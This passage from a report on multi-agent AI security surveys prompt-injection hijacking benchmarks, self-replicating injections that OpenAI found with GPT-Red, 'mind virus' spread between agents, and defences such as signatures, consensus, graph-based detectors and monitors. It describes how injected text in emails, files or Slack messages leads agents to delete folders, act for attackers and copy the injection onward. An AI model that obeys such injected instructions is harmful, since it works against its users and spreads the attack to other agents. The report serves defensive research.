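The success rates reported so far are hard to compare because they come from different systems and attacks. In *ACIARENA*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 28 attacks on six published systems, with 1,356 test cases in all. In each case, one agent is malicious or compromised, and the attacker aims to hijack the task, spoil the answer or steal information. This table shows the percentage of hijacking attempts that succeeded with GPT-4o-mini.

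| System | Programming | Maths | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 100 | – | – | – |
| LLM Debate | 100 | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| Self Consistency | 95 | 28 | 17 | 15 |
| AutoGen | 81 | 19 | 50 | 47 |
| AgentVerse | 48 | 27 | 25 | 23 |
| CAMEL | 20 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Programming was by far the most vulnerable task, as He and colleagues also found, perhaps because a malicious instruction can become a few more lines in a long program. CAMEL's low rates are weak evidence that it is secure. It solved only 14% of the programming problems without any attack, and An and colleagues think that it often failed to carry out the injected instructions rather than resisting them.

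Some defences helped against one kind of attack and made another worse. On MetaGPT's programming tasks, the sandwich defence cut the success rate of attacks that spoil the answer from 80% to zero, but raised the success rate of attacks that steal information from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues explain that the request to steal information looked like part of the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforced it.

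The researchers' defence, ACI-Sentinel, strips an agent's state of everything the task doesn't need. It cut the success rate of hijacking attacks on MetaGPT from 79% to zero, and of theft attacks on AutoGen from 54% to 0.2%. But attacks meant to corrupt AutoGen's answers still succeeded 83% of the time, down from 96%. A wrong answer is harder to remove than an irrelevant request because it looks like part of the work.

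An and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, all of which were old by 2026. Their rates say little about current models.

### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it built to attack its other models, to find self-replicating injections against newer models. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. It succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, against 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models.

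In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its attacking model an extra goal. Each injection also had to make the target repeat the injection in an outgoing channel, such as an email. OpenAI published the results on September 25 in a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, and CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describe several cases:

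- A user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The email contained a request to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, supposedly for indexing. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the injection.
- A fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file.
- On Slack, a series of messages drew an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

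The email and file attacks worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. In each example, one agent copied the injection. OpenAI did not show a chain of agents passing it on, and saw no effects outside simulated tools. The examples therefore show that 2026 models can copy an injection, but not how far it would spread.

OpenAI has responded by including self-replication among the attacks it uses in training, which it expects to make future models more robust. The email case shows why a filter would have trouble with such attacks. The injection called for an ordinary quotation, and DonkeyRail often flagged replies of that kind when they were harmless.

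### Mind viruses and a short warning

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied chains of agents directly. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes agents that adopt it pass it on. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite candidate texts and kept the versions that spread best.

In one experiment, an infected agent messaged five others working on a shared coding project. A text promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily.

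In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could persist only in their files. Some texts also made agents take actions such as deleting files or installing a program from an unknown source. An agent infected the next one 55% of the time if it had copied the text into the file that defines its identity, which it reads at the start of every session, and 17% of the time if it had saved the text elsewhere. At the 55% rate, an infection would keep growing if each infected agent met two new ones.

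GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these action-based texts as Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted AI supremacy. Sonnet 4.6 was immune and often warned the other agent.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the agents' identity file warning of "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". The warning almost completely stopped the spread, even when the researchers evolved new texts to overcome it. Some agents that had received the warning persuaded infected agents to remove the mind virus from their files.

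The one-paragraph warning worked remarkably well, but the method for evolving the texts was simple, and a stronger attacker might do better. The warning also describes the kind of text used in the experiments, so it might not help against a request to quote an email, which doesn't look like an idea meant to spread.

The same evolutionary method failed on a local copy of a social network for agents, where models were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. A partly different version had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* agrees that such ideas are easy to stop for now. But it warns that agents may also influence one another through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter.

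### Spread outside tests

Nobody appears to have documented a self-replicating instruction spreading between agents outside a test. Cohen and colleagues deliberately kept Morris II in the laboratory, and OpenAI found its cases in simulations. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which studies instructions designed to survive being summarized and paraphrased, also used controlled research environments. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spreads between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

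The message-board incident at OpenAI is not an example of a malicious instruction spreading, because no outsider had planted one. Such an instruction could still spread among a few agents unnoticed if nobody logs the messages they send one another.

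## Which defences stop poisoned messages, and which do not?

OWASP recommends four defences against T12: cryptographic authentication of messages, rules for validating what agents send, monitoring for unusual exchanges, and agreement among several agents before critical decisions. Its Playbook 6, a checklist for multi-agent systems, also recommends keeping trust scores for agents, dividing tasks so that an attacker can't collect privileges across several agents, limiting how often each agent can act, and letting agents talk only to those their roles require. It advises cutting off a suspect agent and isolating its memory and message history.

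*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work on agents had the best coverage, at 65.3%. The score measures whether a framework addresses a threat, not whether its advice works. OWASP's playbook includes no test results.

### What a signature proves

To sign a message, an agent uses a private key to compute a code from the text. The recipient checks the code with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the text or signed it with a different key.

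In the expense workflow, signatures stop both attacks on the message bus. An attacker who deletes the $9,000 withdrawal from the payment agent's list, or adds a forty-first claim to the approval agent's list, can't produce a valid signature for the altered list.

Suppose the attacker instead submits a fake $9,000 claim, with hidden text in the receipt that persuades the approval agent to approve the claim. The approval agent signs a list of 41 claims worth $21,000. The payment agent pays them and signs its own list. Both signatures are valid and the lists match, so the reconciliation agent reports no discrepancy. LLM tagging, which labels text with its author's name, would also miss the fake claim.

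A signature also doesn't prove that a message is on time. The stock warning that arrives an hour late would pass the check, and so would an old payment order that an attacker sends again. Timestamps and message numbers let the recipient reject stale messages and duplicates, but they don't prevent delays.

A recipient also cannot verify which model is using the key. OWASP notes that cryptographic attestation, which would prove what is running, does not yet exist for language models.

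### How many liars can a group tolerate?

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different partners. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. If messages are unsigned, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f Byzantine ones, so it needs at least four members to tolerate one.

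A group of three can't reliably agree on an order if one member may be lying. Suppose A sends an order to B and C, who then compare what they heard. A told B to pay, but C reports that A said not to. B can't tell whether A gave them different orders or C is lying.

Adding a fourth member, D, gives B three reports of A's order, one each from A, C and D. If A is honest, at most one report is false, so the majority is right. If A is the liar, B, C and D all faithfully relay what they heard, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same decision. Signatures reduce the number of members needed, because C can no longer misquote A.

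This guarantees that the honest members agree, but not that they are right. Counting identical votes also works poorly with language models, because two honest agents can give different answers or word the same answer differently.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BlockAgents*, had agents vote on quality instead. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe the procedure:

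1. Worker agents propose answers.
2. Evaluator agents judge the answers, and each tries to put its assessments into a block, an entry for a shared log that is hard to alter afterwards.
3. The first evaluator to broadcast a valid block becomes the leader.
4. The other evaluators debate the block and vote on it over several rounds.
5. If a majority accepts the block, it joins the log. Otherwise the process restarts with a new leader.

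The voting rule, called Proof-of-Thought, gives the highest priority to agents that contribute the most valuable insights, according to *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025). The log reveals tampering afterwards, but whether the decision is secure depends on the agents' judgement. An agent that invents evidence for a false fact, like the one Ju and colleagues trained, might earn high priority.

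Jo and Park point out that a series of malicious leaders can force repeated restarts, which are slow with language models. A majority may also accept a leader's mediocre answer when better ones exist. Their alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Workers answer without seeing one another's work, and evaluators score every answer on several criteria. The system combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which limits a dishonest minority's influence.

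DecentLLMs still needs most of its workers and most of its evaluators to be honest. The malicious workers in its tests inserted advertisements or changed numbers at random, which is much cruder than the persuasion in Agent-in-the-Middle. Lee, Yun and colleagues warn in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that attackers can also manipulate systems that rely on agents' own confidence ratings.

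### Five voters and one source

Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. Suppose five agents each err 20% of the time, independently. The majority errs when at least three of them do:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five agents each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs 5.8% of the time. But if all five err together because they read the same poisoned message, the vote still errs 20% of the time, and the four extra agents add expense without reducing the error rate.

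Majority voting helps much less when agents share even some of their errors. Suppose a poisoned message misleads every agent in 10% of cases, and in the rest each agent errs independently 11.1% of the time. Each agent's overall error rate is still 20%, but the majority is wrong about 11% of the time, and adding more voters cannot bring that below 10%.

A defender should therefore count separate sources of information rather than agents. One reconciliation agent that reads the bank statement is a better check on the payment agent than ten agents that read the payment agent's list. The statement can't show that the claim is fake, though, and the hidden text in the receipt might also mislead a second approval agent. Asking the employee's manager whether the expense was real would be safer.

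### Trust scores and limits on communication

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each agent a detector that rates the credibility of incoming messages and drops the lowest-ranked neighbours. These ratings should help against an agent that keeps sending bad messages. They are less useful when a reliable agent has just read a poisoned document, because the agent's good record makes its false report more credible.

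Rate limits can stop an attacker from flooding the system, but one altered message may be enough to change a decision. Role-based limits can also miss an attack that uses only the links agents need for their work, as control-flow hijacking did.

Limiting contact between agents is more promising against self-replicating instructions. Even at the 55% infection rate from the mind-virus experiments, an outbreak would die out if each infected agent's role allowed it only one new contact.

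OWASP recommends isolating an agent's memory and message history. The experiment by Ju and colleagues gives a reason to do this, since false claims survived in saved chats after the attacker's agent had gone. But the defender also has to find the copies in other agents' memories.

### Detecting suspects in the conversation graph

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, look for compromised agents by analysing who said what to whom. After each round of conversation, their system does the following:

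1. It converts each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. It builds a graph in which the agents are points and the messages are arrows between them.
3. A graph neural network, a model that learns from such graphs, repeatedly combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours and the messages they sent.
4. The network estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
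5. The system removes the outgoing links of suspect agents for the next round. They can still receive messages, but can't send any.

In one test, agents running DeepSeek-V3 answered common-sense questions in a star network with attackers present. The share of agents giving wrong answers started at 25% and, after three rounds, rose to 74% without the defence and 29% with it. In a group of 80 agents, the defence cut this share from 23% to 2%, although Wang and colleagues had trained the detector on groups of eight.

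G-Safeguard did badly on some attacks that used malicious tool outputs. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents went wrong with the defence than without it in all four network types. In the star network, the share rose from 17% to 25%.

The detector's accuracy at recognising attackers was mostly above 75%, but the main results don't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because a false alarm silences an honest agent. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the system acts only after some agents are compromised. The attackers in their tests didn't adapt to the detector, for instance by making false messages resemble those of neighbouring agents. G-Safeguard reads text, so it would need changes to handle the caches in Latent-in-the-Middle.

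### Tracing and repairing the damage

Cutting links between agents does not remove the false claims they have already accepted. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find where the poisoning began and undo its effects.

The graph has a separate point for each agent in each round, so it can show how a falsehood moves over time. A fast scan of the agents' responses picks the three most suspicious points. Starting from these, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, reads the messages, memories and tool outputs at neighbouring points. It decides after each step whether to continue or stop.

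GPT-4o-mini then judges which of these points are harmful. A harmful point with no harmful predecessor counts as a source. PropGuard repairs it, for example by removing an instruction or cleaning a memory, then reruns the later steps that depended on it.

This table shows the percentage of agents in a randomly linked network that each attack had compromised after three rounds, with any defence applied. AgentSafe restricts which data agents can share and store.

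| Defence | False answers, common-sense questions | False answers, maths | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 45.7 |
| AgentSafe | 45.3 | 32.7 | 25.0 | 43.7 |
| Challenger | 49.3 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 43.0 |
| Inspector | 36.3 | 41.3 | 13.3 | 25.0 |
| G-Safeguard | 27.3 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| PropGuard | 18.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.7 |

The Challenger and Inspector defences made things worse on maths, although together they had recovered nearly all the performance a programming team had lost. Results for a defence don't carry over well from one task and attack to another.

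Repair also worked better than pruning links. When Yan and colleagues replaced PropGuard's repair step with pruning, its task-level success rate fell from 96.7% to 86.7% under tool attacks and from 93.3% to 85.0% under memory attacks.

In one memory attack, the fast scan picked three honest agents and no attackers. The exploring model still found every attacker, but it also flagged one honest agent. PropGuard only regenerated that agent's answer, which is much less harmful than silencing the agent. Yan and colleagues report source-recovery accuracy but no separate false-alarm rate.

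Training the exploring model took about 10 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and PropGuard runs more slowly than lighter graph-based detectors. In the tests, all the agents used GPT-4o-mini, and the attackers didn't adapt to PropGuard. The model that diagnoses harmful messages must read them, so an attacker could try to inject instructions into it. PropGuard can rerun a discussion, but it can't reverse actions the agents have already taken, such as a bank transfer.

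### Combining defences

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, suggest that separating memory and privileges, and monitoring the network, may remain effective longer than filtering prompts. One of their examples is AgentSafe, which in the results above roughly halved the success of tool attacks but didn't reduce false answers.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a combination of defences on six agents that analyse financial documents. They tried 14 attack routes with 50 attacks each, and combined four defences:

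- Signatures came with a provenance record of the agents and the task behind each message.
- Sanitisers at each agent's boundary checked messages' format and length, and used a classifier to look for instructions.
- Role-scoped permissions blocked any tool call outside an agent's role.
- An anomaly detector looked for unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences of messages.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, by where they entered or what they targeted.

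| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signing and provenance | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Sanitisation | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Role-scoped tools | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, though the category rates in the last row average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack routes. The drop is large either way. The defences complement one another. Sanitisation did the most against poisoned tool outputs, and anomaly detection did the most to protect the orchestrator. Role-scoped tools blocked every attempt to gain extra privileges, because even a fully compromised agent couldn't make the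 forbidden call. Role-scoped tools wouldn't stop a payment agent from paying a fake claim, because that agent is allowed to pay claims.

The result for signing is hard to explain. Paul and Nandy say that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. But their attacker controls only outside content, such as documents, so the poisoned messages would come from genuine agents with valid keys. The provenance record may have exposed some of these messages, but the paper doesn't explain how. More surprisingly, the sanitisers, which inspect the content of messages between agents, didn't reduce these attacks at all.

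Some of the rates also don't fit the stated number of attacks. With 200 attacks through agents' messages, 1.2% would be 2.4 successes.

The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that normally took 4.8 seconds, not counting the anomaly detector, which runs in parallel. The classifier in the sanitisers had a false-positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of clean workflows with 15 messages would trigger at least one false alarm. The anomaly detector draws on *SentinelAgent* (2025), which treats the monitor as trusted and gives it privileged access, so a compromised monitor would be a serious problem.

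A test on one six-agent system can show that such a combination is feasible and fast, but it can't establish a success rate for other systems. The format check would have much less structure to check in a company whose agents exchange free-form text. Paul and Nandy ran the agents on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old models by 2026. They refined the attacks against the prompt instructions but not against the four defences, and they cite a review in which adaptive attacks beat state-of-the-art defences more than 85% of the time. All their attacks were injected instructions, so the test provides little evidence about whether the defences would stop a false figure, which contains no instruction to detect.

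| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message signatures | Changes and forgeries in transit | False messages from genuine agents; delays | Paul and Nandy: 31% to 2.8% for attacks through agents' messages, for unclear reasons |
| Content validation | Bad formats and recognisable instructions | Plausible false figures; unfamiliar attacks | Paul and Nandy: 43% to 9.5% for tool outputs, with 2.3% false positives |
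| Consensus | A minority of liars | Errors that voters share | Jo and Park tested only crude liars; the effect of shared errors follows from arithmetic |
| Trust scores | Agents that repeatedly send bad messages | A reliable agent that somebody has just deceived | Feng and Pan propose a detector; the gap is an inference |
| Rate and role limits | Flooding and wide spread | One false message on a permitted link | Inferred from the attacks, not from a test of the limits |
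| Role-scoped tools | Calls outside an agent's role | Misuse of permitted tools | Paul and Nandy: blocked every observed attempt to gain privileges |
| Cutting suspects' links | Further spread from agents it flags | The first infections; some tool attacks | Wang and colleagues: 74% to 29% in one star network, but worse on tool attacks with Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Tracing and repair | Falsehoods that other agents have already accepted | Actions that nobody can reverse | Yan and colleagues: 45.7% to 7.7% for memory attacks, with no adaptive attacker |
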